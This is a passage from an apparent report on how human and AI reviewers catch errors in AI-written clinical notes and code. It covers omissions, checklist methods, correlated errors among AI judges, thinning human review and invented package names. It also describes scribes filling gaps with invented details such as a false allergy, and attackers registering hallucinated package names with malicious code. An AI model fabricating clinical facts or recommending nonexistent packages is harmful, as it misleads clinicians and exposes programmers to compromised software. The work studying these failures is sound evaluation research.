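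The code that recalculates a number has to compute the quantity the sentence describes. The program missed two of the 16 errors that people found by hand, and in both cases the agent's code correctly computed something slightly different. The paper that reported 14 series instead of 12 passed because the code counted the variants too. A person has to compare the calculation with the sentence to notice the mismatch.

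A reviewer who recalculates a number also has to start from the right record. The transcript shows that the scribe should not have written an HbA1c of 7.0%, but the "about 7.7%" in it is only what someone remembered. The doctor needs the laboratory report for the actual value.

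## Omissions

Omissions are harder to detect by reading than wrong numbers, because there is nothing on the page for the reader to question. For example, the sample briefing leaves out that falls became more frequent among patients with cognitive impairment. The surrounding sentences would look the same if the trial had found no such increase.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) explains why omissions are hard to review. A reviewer can challenge an extra item in a list because it is written down. To find a missing item, the reviewer has to think of it, which the writer failed to do.

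Looking for omissions also takes more reading. A reviewer can check for wrong content by comparing each sentence of a summary with the source. To check for omissions, they have to go through the source, which is usually much longer, and decide what matters. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, built a system that flags both kinds of error in AI-written medical summaries. For one set of hospital stays, the average record had 115 sentences and the average summary about 17. To keep the risk of unflagged errors below 15%, the system had to flag about two sentences of the summary as possibly unsupported, but 71 sentences of the record as possibly omitted. (The 15% is the chance of leaving any unsupported sentence unflagged in the first case and the average share of omissions left unflagged in the second, so the two workloads aren't strictly comparable.)

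### Gaps that show and gaps that leave no trace

Readers can infer some omissions from the rest of the text. In the scribe census described earlier, one product repeatedly dropped the diagnosis. For example, a clinician told a patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, and the note included the advice for that condition but did not name it. Fox and colleagues count 53 findings of this kind from 22 consultations. A doctor reading such a note can see that the plan has no stated reason. A note that records a prescription but does not mention allergies is also visibly incomplete, at least to someone who knows what such notes normally contain.

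A reader can tell that something is missing, but often can't tell what. For example, they might guess a missing diagnosis of gastroenteritis from the advice given to the patient, but not whether the patient is allergic to penicillin.

Other omissions leave no sign in the note. In one consultation, the clinician told the patient to stay off work until the problem was sorted out, but the note's plan left this out. Most plans contain no such instruction, so the note looked complete. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) gives more examples from a pilot at the University of California, Davis. One draft left out a CT scan that the clinician had discussed, and another left out what the patient had said about weight loss and fatigue. Only someone who remembered the visit or had a recording of it could have detected these omissions.

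Standard headings can make omissions visible. If a template has a line for allergies, a missing answer leaves the line blank. This works only if the writer leaves unknowns blank, but the scribes in the census often filled them with invented details, such as the aspirin allergy described earlier.

### Learning from what is absent

Psychologists have found that animals and people learn more readily from the presence of something than from its absence, which they call the feature-positive effect. In the late 1960s, Jenkins and Sainsbury trained pigeons on pairs of displays that differed only in one small feature, such as a dot. When the display with the feature brought food, the pigeons learned to peck at it and ignore the other. When the display without the feature brought food, they mostly failed to learn the difference.

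Newman, Wolff and Hearst reported the same effect in college students in 1980. The students saw groups of symbols, learned which groups counted as "good", and tried to work out the rule. They found the rule much more easily when the good groups contained a particular symbol than when the good groups lacked it, although the two puzzles are logically equivalent.

These experiments tested how people discover a rule over many trials, not how they review a draft. They may explain why reviewers overlook gaps, but they don't measure how often this happens.

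### How common omissions are in AI clinical notes

Three audits, led by Biro, Anderson and Kernberg, found that omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors in AI-written clinical notes. In the scribe census, they made up 23.1%. The table, based mainly on Fox and colleagues' comparison, shows how each group counted.

| Notes checked | How reviewers identified errors | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Two commercial scribes (Biro) | Junior doctors flagged errors in notes of conversations they had just read aloud | 83% and 54% of errors |
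| Five commercial scribes (Anderson) | Graders used a scoring guide for each simulated visit | 76% of errors |
| ChatGPT-4 working from transcripts (Kernberg) | Two clinical experts used a list of key elements | 86% of errors |
| Three commercial scribes (census) | AI reviewers rejected any proposed error they defensibly could | 23% of findings, 15% of notes |
| One commercial scribe (Taylor) | Physicians judged drafts of their own visits | 18% of notes |

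Part of the spread comes from the products, since the same reviewers checked both scribes in the first row and the results still differ by 29 percentage points. It also depends on what reviewers count as an omission, because a good note leaves out much of what people say in a consultation. A reviewer can show that a dose is wrong by pointing to the transcript, but to show that a fact is an omission, they also have to argue that the note needed it.

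The census accepted that argument only when it was strong. The model that searched for errors proposed 1,284 omissions, and the reviewing panel upheld 6.1% of them, compared with 24.6% of the proposed fabrications. If the panel had upheld both at the same rate, omissions would have been the largest class of error.

Fox and colleagues had a model re-examine 40 of the rejected omissions. In 17, it judged that the missing fact was not important enough, and in 9 that a note of this kind did not need it. In another 10, the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. The panel treated a fact as recorded wherever it appeared, whereas some other methods count it as missing unless it is in the proper section. The model considered only three of the rejections mistaken. (In the remaining case, the transcript had never contained the fact.)

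The share of omissions among upheld errors also depends on the reviewer. When two AI models judged the same proposed errors under the same strict instruction, omissions made up 22% of the errors one model upheld and 34% of those the other upheld.

Some of the disagreement disappears when studies count the same thing. In Taylor's pilot, physicians reported an omission in 64 of 356 drafts (18%), and the census found omissions in 15.4% of notes. The pilot's figure rises to 45% if omissions are counted as a share of all the problems the physicians reported.

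The physicians judged whether the draft left out anything they would have included in their own note. They rated seven of the 64 omissions as potentially serious risks to the patient if left uncorrected. They usually assessed the draft within hours of the visit, but they worked from memory and could not report details they had forgotten, so the 18% figure is probably too low.

### How well AI models notice what is missing

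*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 14 language models could list the lines missing from a copy of a document when they were also given the original. About a tenth of the lines had been removed from each copy. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and proposed changes to code. An ordinary file-comparison program can find the missing lines almost instantly. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 score of 71%. F1 combines the share of the missing lines that a model listed with the share of its listed lines that were really missing.

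Added lines were much easier to detect than missing ones. Fu and colleagues inserted text from *Harry Potter* into the poems and code changes, and the three models they tested scored about 99% on the poems and at least 86% on the code. On omissions, the same models scored 56.9% lower on average.

The proposed explanation is that these models use attention, which gives some parts of a text more weight than others, and a gap contains no text to weight. In support of this, scores rose by 35.7% on average when a placeholder marked each missing line. However, the placeholders also revealed how many lines were missing and where, which may account for some of the improvement. A reviewer of a real draft can't insert them without already knowing where the gaps are.

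The models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is discouraging for anyone using them to check a nearly complete draft. All the models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones probably score higher.

Chen and colleagues found a similar imbalance when models reviewed answer keys, the lists of acceptable answers to test questions. The models detected planted extra answers six to seven times as often as planted omissions. If reviewers mostly find things to remove, repeated review could be harmful, because each round would shorten the list without restoring missing answers.

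Models do much better when they can judge items one at a time. In another of Chen and colleagues' tests, models received a short list of words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". GPT-5.1 scored 67% when it had to list all the words that fitted the rule, and 93% when it judged each word separately. When it could reason before answering, it scored 98% on listing, perhaps because it went through the words one by one.

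### A test with 500 pairs of clinical notes

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, August 2026), from the team that produced the scribe census, tested AI reviewers on 500 pairs of notes. Each pair consisted of a complete note and a copy with one planted error. The copy lacked a fact in 298 pairs and contained something added or altered in the other 202.

The researchers could not treat clinicians' own notes as complete. They had AI models compare 98 clinician-written notes with their transcripts, and the models found important differences in every note, averaging about 11 in the British notes and 7 in the American ones. More than half of the differences in the British notes were missing facts, so omissions are common in human notes too, at least by this strict standard. The researchers therefore used models to list the facts in each transcript, added the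 missing facts to the notes, and then made copies with one fact removed from each.

Removing a fact completely from a clinical note was difficult because about a third of the recorded facts appeared in more than one place. When the researchers tried to delete every trace of a fact, 44% of their attempts failed, mostly because the note still contained the fact or no longer read naturally.

They then tested eight versions of a simple AI reviewer, all using the same GPT model. The versions differed in three ways:

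- whether the instructions asked about missing information as well as unsupported statements
- whether the reviewer answered yes or no or gave a score from 0 to 10
- whether it judged each note once or eight times.

The first measure was how often a reviewer rated the flawed note below its complete counterpart, with ties counting as half. Guessing would score 0.5. The eight versions scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on wrong content, but between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. The pattern held when two of the versions were run on a Gemini model, with scores of 0.95 and 0.96 on wrong content and 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions.

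In practice a reviewer has no complete copy of the note to compare it with. None of the eight versions could reliably pick out notes with omissions in this situation. The versions that answered yes or no and were told to look for gaps flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the complete ones. The Gemini model did better with one of the same prompts, flagging 20% of the notes with omissions and 2% of the complete ones, so this result depends on the model.

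Fox and colleagues tried several ways to improve the reviewers. They took a reviewer that their company uses in its evaluations and added an explicit instruction to report important omissions. This raised its detection rate from 13% to 26%, but it still flagged 12% of complete notes. Repeating the review and having a program rewrite the prompt helped little. When they let one of the simple reviewers reason at length before answering, its score on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.67. Its score on wrong content rose too, so the difference between the two scores remained.

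### Turning the search for gaps into a checklist

Fox and colleagues got better results by replacing the question "is anything missing?" with a series of questions about particular facts. Their method has five steps.

1. A model reads the transcript, without the note, and lists the medically important facts. There are about 39 per consultation.
2. A second model removes unsupported and duplicate facts and grades the others by importance.
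3. A model checks whether the note records each remaining fact fully, partly or not at all.
4. The second model looks again at every fact marked as absent.
5. A program flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent, and names that fact.

Suppose a patient mentions an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin and the note leaves it out. In the first step, a model puts the allergy on the list, and in the third, a model checks whether the note records it. The model that writes the list never sees the note, so the note's contents can't influence the list.

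On a subset of the notes, flagging any missing critical fact caught 20.6% of the notes with an omission. Flagging notes that covered a low share of the listed facts caught 7.6%, with the same false alarm rate. Complete notes covered 95.3% of the listed facts on average and notes with an omission covered 92.9%, because one missing fact among about 38 hardly changes the share.

A list of facts helped the reviewer more when it gave a separate answer for each fact. Its score for telling flawed notes from complete ones rose from 0.57 to 0.63 when it had the list but still rated the note as a whole. With a similar list and a separate answer for each fact, it scored 0.79.

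A cheaper method puts the whole procedure into one prompt. The prompt tells a model to list the facts and then check them, and lets it reason as it works. The table compares both methods with two of the simple reviewers.

| AI reviewer | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, score from 0 to 10, eight judgements | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Simple, yes or no, eight judgements | 42.3% | 32.1% |
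| Checklist in separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Checklist in one prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The separate steps cost about 45 cents a note and the single prompt about 5 cents. The single prompt finds more omissions, but it returns only a score, so someone still has to work out what is missing.

Fox and colleagues built the test notes from lists of facts, which could favour a method that also uses lists. They point out that a cruder checklist, with different prompts and facts extracted by a different model, distinguished flawed notes from complete ones about as well. A physician also examined ten notes on which the step-by-step method and the best simple reviewer disagreed, without knowing which verdict came from which, and judged the step-by-step method correct every time. But the physician was one of the researchers and had designed the method.

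Checking for omissions in this way doesn't replace checking for wrong content, because a note can cover every fact on the list and also contain an invented one. The step-by-step method's coverage score reached only 0.66 on wrong content, well below the simple reviewers. A full check therefore has to compare the source against the draft to find omissions, and the draft against the source to find other errors.

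### What the checklist still misses

Even the better method missed 63% of the notes with an omission. It did best on critical facts, catching 59% of omissions, compared with 40% for the separate steps.

Both methods nearly always missed an omission when the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note. The separate steps flagged none of 57 such notes and the single prompt flagged four. These omissions lose the least information, since a careful reader can still find the fact. But in 90% of the cases the researchers built, the surviving mention was under a different heading. A doctor who looks only at the allergy list will miss an allergy mentioned in the patient's history.

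The error rates also changed on real scribe output. Fox and colleagues tried both methods on 261 notes from their census, 87 with a confirmed omission and 174 in which the census had found no error. The separate steps flagged 52% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 22% of the others. The single prompt flagged 85% and 44%, respectively. Some of the apparent false alarms may be real omissions, because the census used strict criteria and real notes usually leave out more than one thing.

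With a stricter cut-off, the single prompt flagged 32% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 5% of the others. At those rates, if 15% of a clinic's notes had an omission, the prompt would raise almost one false alarm for every correct flag and miss two-thirds of the notes with omissions.

A checklist can't reveal anything missing from the source used to write it. The abstract of the trial in the sample briefing gives no separate figures for patients with cognitive impairment, so a list of facts drawn from the abstract would omit that result, just as the briefing does. Sound recordings have a similar limit. Fox and colleagues cite a simulated study of patients going through their medicines, in which video removed almost all the omissions that occurred with sound alone.

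### Whether people share the weakness

The best evidence on human reviewers comes from Bedi and colleagues, who had three clinicians carry out 75 reviews of AI-written summaries. The clinicians had the source beside them and highlighted important content missing from the summary. Without help, they found 50.4% of the omissions, and each review took about 11 minutes. Someone who reads a summary without the source, or without instructions to look for gaps, would probably find fewer.

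In about half of the reviews, the system also highlighted passages that the summary might have left out. In those reviews, the clinicians found 60.3% of the omissions themselves, an increase that could be due to chance. Together, the clinicians and the system covered 79.0%, and the reviews took no longer. When a model checked the edited summaries, omissions had fallen by similar amounts with and without the system's help, so the highlighting may not have improved the finished summaries.

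In this study, an AI model labelled the omissions, using a human-written summary as a guide. When two clinicians separately labelled omissions in a sample of the documents, they agreed only partly, and less on short consultation notes. Some of the omissions that reviewers were counted as missing may therefore be details they had seen and thought unimportant.

Bedi and colleagues don't report how much wrong content the clinicians found without help, so the study can't show whether people are worse at finding omissions than at finding wrong content. They may not be worse when an omission disrupts the sentence. The proofreaders in Harris and Perfetti's experiment found missing words about as often as repeated ones. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which 12 radiologists looked for words missing from reports, where the surrounding text made the gaps detectable. They found 62% on average, with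 individual results from 42% to 92%. Neither result is much evidence of how well people find omissions that don't disrupt the text.

Human reviewers can use a checklist too, though none of these studies tested whether it helps them find more omissions. For instance, before opening the sample briefing, a reviewer could list every adverse result and every group of patients with separate figures from the full trial reports. Writing the list first is probably better, because someone who has already read the briefing may take its contents as a guide to what matters.

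## Errors in AI-written code

A reviewer can check a program by reading its code or by testing it, which means running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. Since the 1970s, researchers have compared how well the two methods find the same faults (mistakes in the code that can make a program behave wrongly).

*A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025), a review of published studies, concludes that faults are widespread in AI-written code. The studies most often reported "functional" and "stability" faults, roughly programs that do the wrong thing and programs that crash.

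### Three faults in six lines

The following invented Python function selects the patients who should receive the falls education described in the sample briefing. The hospital plans to give this education to everyone aged 60 or over.

```python
def needs_education(born, today):
    """Return True if the patient is aged 60 or over."""
    age = today.year - born.year
    if today < born.replace(year=today.year):
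        age = age - 1
    return age > 60
```

The function subtracts the patient's year of birth from the current year. It then finds this year's birthday by replacing the birth year with the current year in the date of birth, and takes one year off the age if that birthday is still to come.

Suppose a programmer has written three tests, all for 1 June 2026. The function should return True for a patient born on 10 March 1951, who is 75, and False for one born on 10 March 1986, who is 40, and one born on 2 June 1966, who will turn 60 the next day. The function passes all three tests, which together run every line of it, but it still has three faults.

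1. The last line accepts only patients older than 60, but the description includes those who are exactly 60. A reader can find this fault by comparing the two lines. The tests miss it because none of the test patients is 60.

2. The function crashes in 2026 for a patient born on 29 February 1952, because 2026 has no 29 February and Python cannot create the birthday. In 2028, a leap year, the same patient causes no problem. Readers could predict the crash if they thought of leap years and knew how `replace` handles them, but most would probably see nothing wrong. Running the function with that date of birth reveals the fault at once.

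3. The hospital has decided not to give the standard programme to patients with cognitive impairment, because of the trial result that the briefing left out. Nobody told the model, so the function ignores cognitive impairment. The code does what its description requires in this respect, and the tests are based on the same description. Even a machine-checked proof would confirm only that the function selects the right ages. To find the fault, a reviewer has to know about the hospital's decision.

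Some unwritten requirements are common knowledge in a profession, and a reviewer who knows them can spot violations by reading the code. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on code that was wrong only by the conventions of a particular field. One function called for aircraft maintenance only after a plane had passed its limits for both flying hours and flight cycles, although passing either limit should be enough. Detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how obscure the convention was and the family of models used. Each experiment used only five functions, so the range is more informative than any single rate. Code that violates a decision made inside one hospital would be harder still to catch, since no model could have learned of the decision from public text.

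### Formal inspection

Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976) describes a strict method of reading code that IBM had been using for several years. An inspection has five steps and usually four participants: a moderator (preferably from an unrelated project), the program's designer, the programmer who wrote the code, and a tester.

1. An overview introduces the team to the design.
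2. Each member studies the material alone, along with lists of common errors and the clues that reveal them.
3. The team meets, and one member explains the program in their own words, covering every piece of logic and every branch at least once. The others point out errors. The moderator records them, and the team does not discuss how to correct them.
4. The designer or programmer corrects the errors.
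5. The moderator makes sure that every error has been dealt with. If more than 5% of the material has changed, the team inspects all of it again.

Fagan advises against meetings longer than two hours, because teams then start to find fewer errors. He gives a rate of about 150 lines of code an hour for systems programs. He also found that people had to be taught or prompted to find errors, so his checklists contain narrow questions, such as whether each branch of the program tests the correct condition. Similarly, in more recent results, AI reviewers found more errors when their instructions named specific things to check.

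The inspectors check the program against its specification, a document that sets out what the program should do, and count any departure as an error. Inspection is therefore partly an external check by this report's definitions.

Fagan describes a program of 4,439 statements at the insurer Aetna, where inspections of the design and code found 38 errors per thousand statements and the programmers' own testing found another eight per thousand. The final acceptance test and six months of use revealed no more, so inspection had found 82% of the known errors. Most of the logic errors were omissions, which suggests that people can find many omissions if they work through a program step by step with a specification beside them. In a systems programming project, inspections found about two-thirds of the errors reported during development. Both figures leave out errors that nobody found, so the true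 detection rates may be lower.

### Reading compared with testing

Basili and Selby (1985; journal version 1987), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, compared code reading with two kinds of testing. In the study, 42 students and 32 professional programmers from NASA and one of its contractors looked for 34 faults in four programs of 145 to 365 lines. The original programmers had made many of these faults themselves. Each participant used all three methods, each on a different program.

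- In code reading, they had the code and the specification but could not run the program. They worked out what each small part did, combined these into a description of the whole, and compared it with the specification.
- In functional testing, they had the specification and could run the program but could not see its code. They chose inputs based on the specification, including values at the limits of what it allowed.
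- In structural testing, they had the code and chose inputs that would run every statement in it. They received the specification only afterwards and then looked for wrong results.

The professionals found the most faults by reading. The programs they checked had between 7 and 12 faults each.

| Method | Faults found per program | Faults found per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Code reading | 5.09 | 3.33 |
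| Functional testing | 4.47 | 1.84 |
| Structural testing | 3.25 | 1.82 |

Reading did best even though the code had no explanatory comments and the professionals mainly used functional testing in their own work. They had expected functional testing to be the most effective.

In one group of students, reading and functional testing were about equally good, and both beat structural testing. In the other group, the three methods did not differ significantly. Basili and Selby also cite two experiments from the 1970s. Reading did worse than testing in one and equally well in the other. Those experiments used other ways of reading, so the step-by-step method may have helped the NASA programmers.

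Across all 74 participants, reading and functional testing found nearly the same share of the faults, but they were good at different types.

| Type of fault | Code reading | Functional testing | Structural testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface: a wrong assumption about another part of the program | 47% | 31% | 25% |
| Control: the program takes the wrong branch | 43% | 67% | 49% |
| Computation: a wrong calculation | 71% | 64% | 59% |
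| Initialization: a wrong starting value | 65% | 75% | 46% |
| Data: wrong use of a data structure | 21% | 28% | 27% |
| Omission: necessary code is missing | 56% | 61% | 39% |
| All faults | 54% | 55% | 41% |

(Omissions also count under the other types.) Reading was significantly better than both kinds of testing at finding interface faults, and functional testing was significantly better than the other two methods at finding control faults. A team that used only reading or only functional testing would therefore miss some faults that the other finds more easily.

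Structural testing did poorly on omissions because testers choose inputs to run the existing code, and nothing prompts them to try a case that the programmer forgot. In 44% of cases, structural testers found no omissions. Readers and functional testers found more than half of the omissions, but they had a specification that listed what was missing. The specification would not have helped them with a requirement that nobody had written down, such as the hospital's decision about cognitive impairment.

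Testing can miss a fault because the inputs don't trigger it or because the tester doesn't notice the wrong result. On average, the testers' inputs made 68% of the faults visible in the program's output, and the testers noticed about 70% of those. One fault was a misspelling in an error message, "word to long". Nearly three-quarters of the testers who made the message appear did not report the misspelling, and only 17% of the code readers reported it. Some may have noticed it and thought it too trivial to mention.

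The share of statements run was also a poor guide to how well a program had been tested. The testers' inputs ran an average of 97% of the statements, and testers who ran a larger share did not find more faults.

The professionals thought they had found 75% of the faults but had found about 50%. Code readers' estimates were closest to their actual results, while functional testers' estimates were unrelated to how many faults they had found. A reviewer's confidence is therefore weak evidence that a program has no faults, especially after testing.

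The programs were tiny by today's standards, and computers can now rerun thousands of tests automatically after each change, so the figures for faults found per hour are out of date. The differences between types of fault probably still apply, because they depend on what each method lets a person see.

### What code reviews find

Most teams now use a lighter form of review than Fagan's. A programmer submits a proposed change, often called a pull request, and one or more colleagues read it, comment on it and approve it. Most of their comments are about how easy the code will be to maintain.

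*What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009) classified the problems that reviewers raised in nine reviews at a software company and 23 by students. It separated functional defects, which may make the program fail, from "evolvability" defects, which make code harder to understand or change, such as uninformative names, misleading comments and unused functions. After false alarms were removed, evolvability defects made up 77% of the defects found in the company's reviews and 85% of those found in the students'.

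*Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects* reports a similar split, about 75% to 25%, among more than 1,400 changes that reviews led to in two open-source projects.

These percentages show what kinds of problems reviewers found, not what share of the existing problems they found. Reviewers who make 15 comments about maintenance and five about wrong behaviour may have found every functional fault or only a tenth of them. Mäntylä and Lassenius also note that the programmers had briefly tested their code before review, which would have removed some functional faults.

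Comments about maintenance are still useful. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an experiment with two systems that did the same job, in which programmers took 28% longer to add features to the poorly structured one and 36% longer to correct its errors. But a long list of comments on an AI-written change doesn't mean that anyone has checked what the code does.

Programmers may expect code reviews to find more defects than they do. In a survey of 873 programmers at Microsoft, 44% gave finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code. But of 570 review comments from the company, 29% suggested improvements to the code and only 14% pointed out defects, mostly simple mistakes in logic. Some programmers complained that reviewers focused on formatting because it was easy, and one had seen reviewers do this while missing security problems.

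Reviews may also be less thorough for the files that need them most. *Investigating Code Review Practices in Defective Files* (2015) examined 11,736 reviews from the open-source system Qt and found that files that later turned out to have defects had received less rigorous reviews than files that did not. This doesn't prove that better reviews would have prevented the defects, since code that is hard to understand may be both harder to review and more likely to contain mistakes.

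### Invented packages

Programmers usually download some of their code as ready-made packages from public registries, such as PyPI for Python. Language models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist, much as they fabricate references.

An invented package name can look right because package names follow loose conventions, often combining a subject with a task. A programmer who has never heard of `falls-risk-calculator` can't tell from the name whether it exists. A name may also belong to a real package in another programming language. *PackMonitor* (2026) counts such packages as invented too, because the programmer cannot use them.

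Spracklen and colleagues presented a large study of software packages invented by AI models at a security conference in 2025. According to *PackMonitor*, they gave 16 models about 40,000 programming questions and collected more than a million package recommendations. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) notes that the rate of invented packages in this study and another early one depended on the model, its size and the programming language.

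*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) checked the package names that eight models recommended against saved copies of the registries. With ordinary settings, 24.7% of the Python packages did not exist. The rate fell to 11.5% when the models first received relevant reference material. Some of the models were very small, and nearly half the packages that one of them recommended did not exist. Today's leading models probably do much better.

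The rate also depends on how researchers count the packages in Python's standard library, which programmers don't need to download. Treating these packages as invented because they were missing from the registry would have raised the rate from 24.7% to 32.3%. A reviewer who relies only on a registry search can make the same mistake.

If a model invents a package name that nobody has registered, installation fails and the programmer soon discovers the error. An invented name is more dangerous when someone has registered it. *PackMonitor* describes how attackers can collect the names that popular models often invent, register them before programmers try to install them, and put malicious code in the packages. A registry search will then find the package, and the installation will work. If the package also does what the programmer wanted, the program may pass its tests.

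A registry search shows whether a package exists on the day of the search, but not whether it is safe. To judge its safety, a reviewer can check who publishes the package, how long it has existed and who else uses it, or read its code. An organisation can also keep a list of approved packages and require a separate check before anyone adds to it.

### How people review AI-written code

Recent studies of AI-written code describe how much reviewing people do, which is easier to measure than how many faults they find. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their pull requests within a year. By April 2026, the average developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.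 The company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored.

The total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while about half continued to receive an approval with no comment.

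Reviewers seem to have been at least as careful with AI-written code as with other code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month and adjusted for size, the AI-authored ones received about 9% more human comments and were just as likely to have a human reviewer. The decline affected reviewing across the company.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar decline in a larger set of 54,000 to 162,000 pull requests per quarter, with human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code falling by roughly half since early 2024. AI-written pull requests were typically about 8 percentage points less likely than others to have a human review, but this gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor. The fall in comments suggests that reviewers are paying less attention, though it could also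 mean that AI tools now deal with minor problems before a person sees the code.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey with follow-up interviews, found no evidence that using AI for review removes the difficulty of handling so many pull requests. The interviews suggest that people may turn to AI reviewers because they already have too much to review. One interviewee sometimes checked an AI comment by going to the line of code it was attached to and judging the code independently.

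### What reversions fail to measure

When a change causes trouble, a team can revert it by submitting another change that undoes it. If thinner reviews were letting more faults through, we might expect more reversions. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that were reversions fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-authored pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next week or two.

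He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems fair. It is much weaker evidence that the code contains no more faults than before, because a team reverts a change only after someone notices a problem and decides that undoing the change is the best response.

This measure could miss all three faults in the invented function. If the function leaves out 60-year-olds, no error message appears, and staff may assume that those patients did not qualify. The leap-day crash may not happen for months. The missing rule about cognitive impairment could go unnoticed until someone investigates a fall, and even then the programmer would probably add the rule in a new pull request instead of reverting the old one.

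He and colleagues estimate that by April 2026, AI use at the company was associated with 2.6 times as many bug fixes per developer, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. They had no records linking each fix to the fault it corrected, so the extra fixes may have corrected old faults or new ones in AI-written code.

Rapid growth in the number of changes can also make the share of reversions look too low. Suppose a team reverts 2% of its changes, always three months after approving them, and the number of changes grows by 10% a month. Each month's reversions will equal only about 1.5% of that month's changes, because they undo changes from an earlier, smaller batch. Even if the true share stays the same, a company that makes three times as many changes will release about three times as many that it later has to revert.

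He and colleagues acknowledge that reversions and follow-up fixes miss defects, incidents and maintenance problems. A company could measure how many faults its reviewers catch by planting known faults in a sample of changes, as the *BMJ* did with research papers. It would need to remove any missed faults before release. The sample would need to include different types of fault, since reviewers who find most wrong calculations may still miss most failures to meet unwritten requirements.

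## Choosing an external check, and how checks fail

Once an organisation knows which kinds of error its reviewers miss, it can choose an external check for each kind. The table lists the quickest check that exposes each kind of error. Researchers have seldom timed individual checks, so the times marked "est." are rough estimates.

| Error | Cheapest sufficient check | What it proves | What it leaves open | Rough cost |
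|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated reference, court case or package | Register look-up | The thing exists | Whether it supports the claim or, for a package, is safe to install | 1–3 minutes by hand (est.); 11 seconds for ten references with *CiteAudit* |
| Misstated source | Comparison with the source passage | The source supports the sentence as worded | Whether the source is right, and whether another passage qualifies it | 5–10 minutes per claim (est.) |
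| Wrong total, percentage or statistic | Recalculation | The figure follows from its inputs | Whether the inputs are right and the calculation matches the sentence | Seconds to minutes if the data are at hand (est.) |
| Code that behaves wrongly | Running the code | The results are right for the inputs tried | All other inputs, and requirements nobody wrote down | Seconds per run (est.); Basili and Selby's professionals found about 1.8 faults an hour by testing |
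| Omission | Comparison with an independently made list | Every item on the list is present | Anything missing from the list | 5–45 cents per clinical note with Fox and colleagues' AI checklists |
| Wrong value in the record itself | New measurement | The value at the time and place of measurement | Measurement error, and whether the value was different before | Minutes for a recount, years for a clinical trial (est.) |

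The table omits misspellings and contradictions because a reader can detect them in the text, although correcting a contradiction may require one of these checks.

A reviewer who plans to open a cited source can skip looking it up in a register, because opening it shows that the work exists and what it says.

Few drafts need a new measurement, but one is necessary when the record itself may be wrong. If ward staff never reported some falls, an incorrect briefing will still match the incident log, and only someone who observes the wards or asks the patients can find the missing falls.

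### What makes a check external

A person, a model or an ordinary program can do an external check. A second model does one when it opens the cited source or runs the calculation, but not when it only rereads the draft.

Adding more models that only read gives less assurance than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer for each of the 1,000 pairs was the majority view of 100 people. Each model was wrong on about a third of the pairs, and all nine were wrong on 51 of them, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Kohli converts this overlap into a number of independent votes:

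k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine models with φ = 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same average correlation can't raise that number above 1/φ, or about 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were right 91% of the time.

Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

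*JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) compared reading with external checking, using the same checkers for both. Three small models judged short factual claims, half of them true and half with one number or name changed. When the models saw only the claim, a majority accepted 42.7% of the claims with a wrong number and 11.9% of those with a wrong name. When they also received a trusted reference, they accepted none of the false claims and all of the true ones.

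That is close to a best case, because each reference directly contradicted the altered detail. In a harder test with larger models, the majority accepted 44 of 190 false scientific claims when given no reference. When the models then checked the claims they had accepted against the abstracts of the relevant papers, they still accepted two.

The reference made the models worse at detecting claims that contradicted themselves, raising the share they accepted from 1.3% to 13.8%. Perhaps they compared each claim with the reference and checked less carefully whether the claim was consistent. Reviewers therefore still need to read claims closely when they have an external check.

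An external check can also fail because the reviewer doesn't use it. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) describes an experiment in which an AI reviewer checked short briefs containing nine figures from company accounts. The reviewer could use a tool to look up one line of the accounts at a time. It corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where it looked up a line that exposed the error. In the 16 reviews where it missed an error, it had never looked up such a line.

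### Fact-checking with retrieved evidence

Some fact-checking systems find their own evidence. They search a collection of documents and pass the most relevant passages to a model, which classifies them as supporting the claim, refuting it or giving too little information. Such a system can fail to find the evidence, misjudge what it finds, or find evidence that is wrong.

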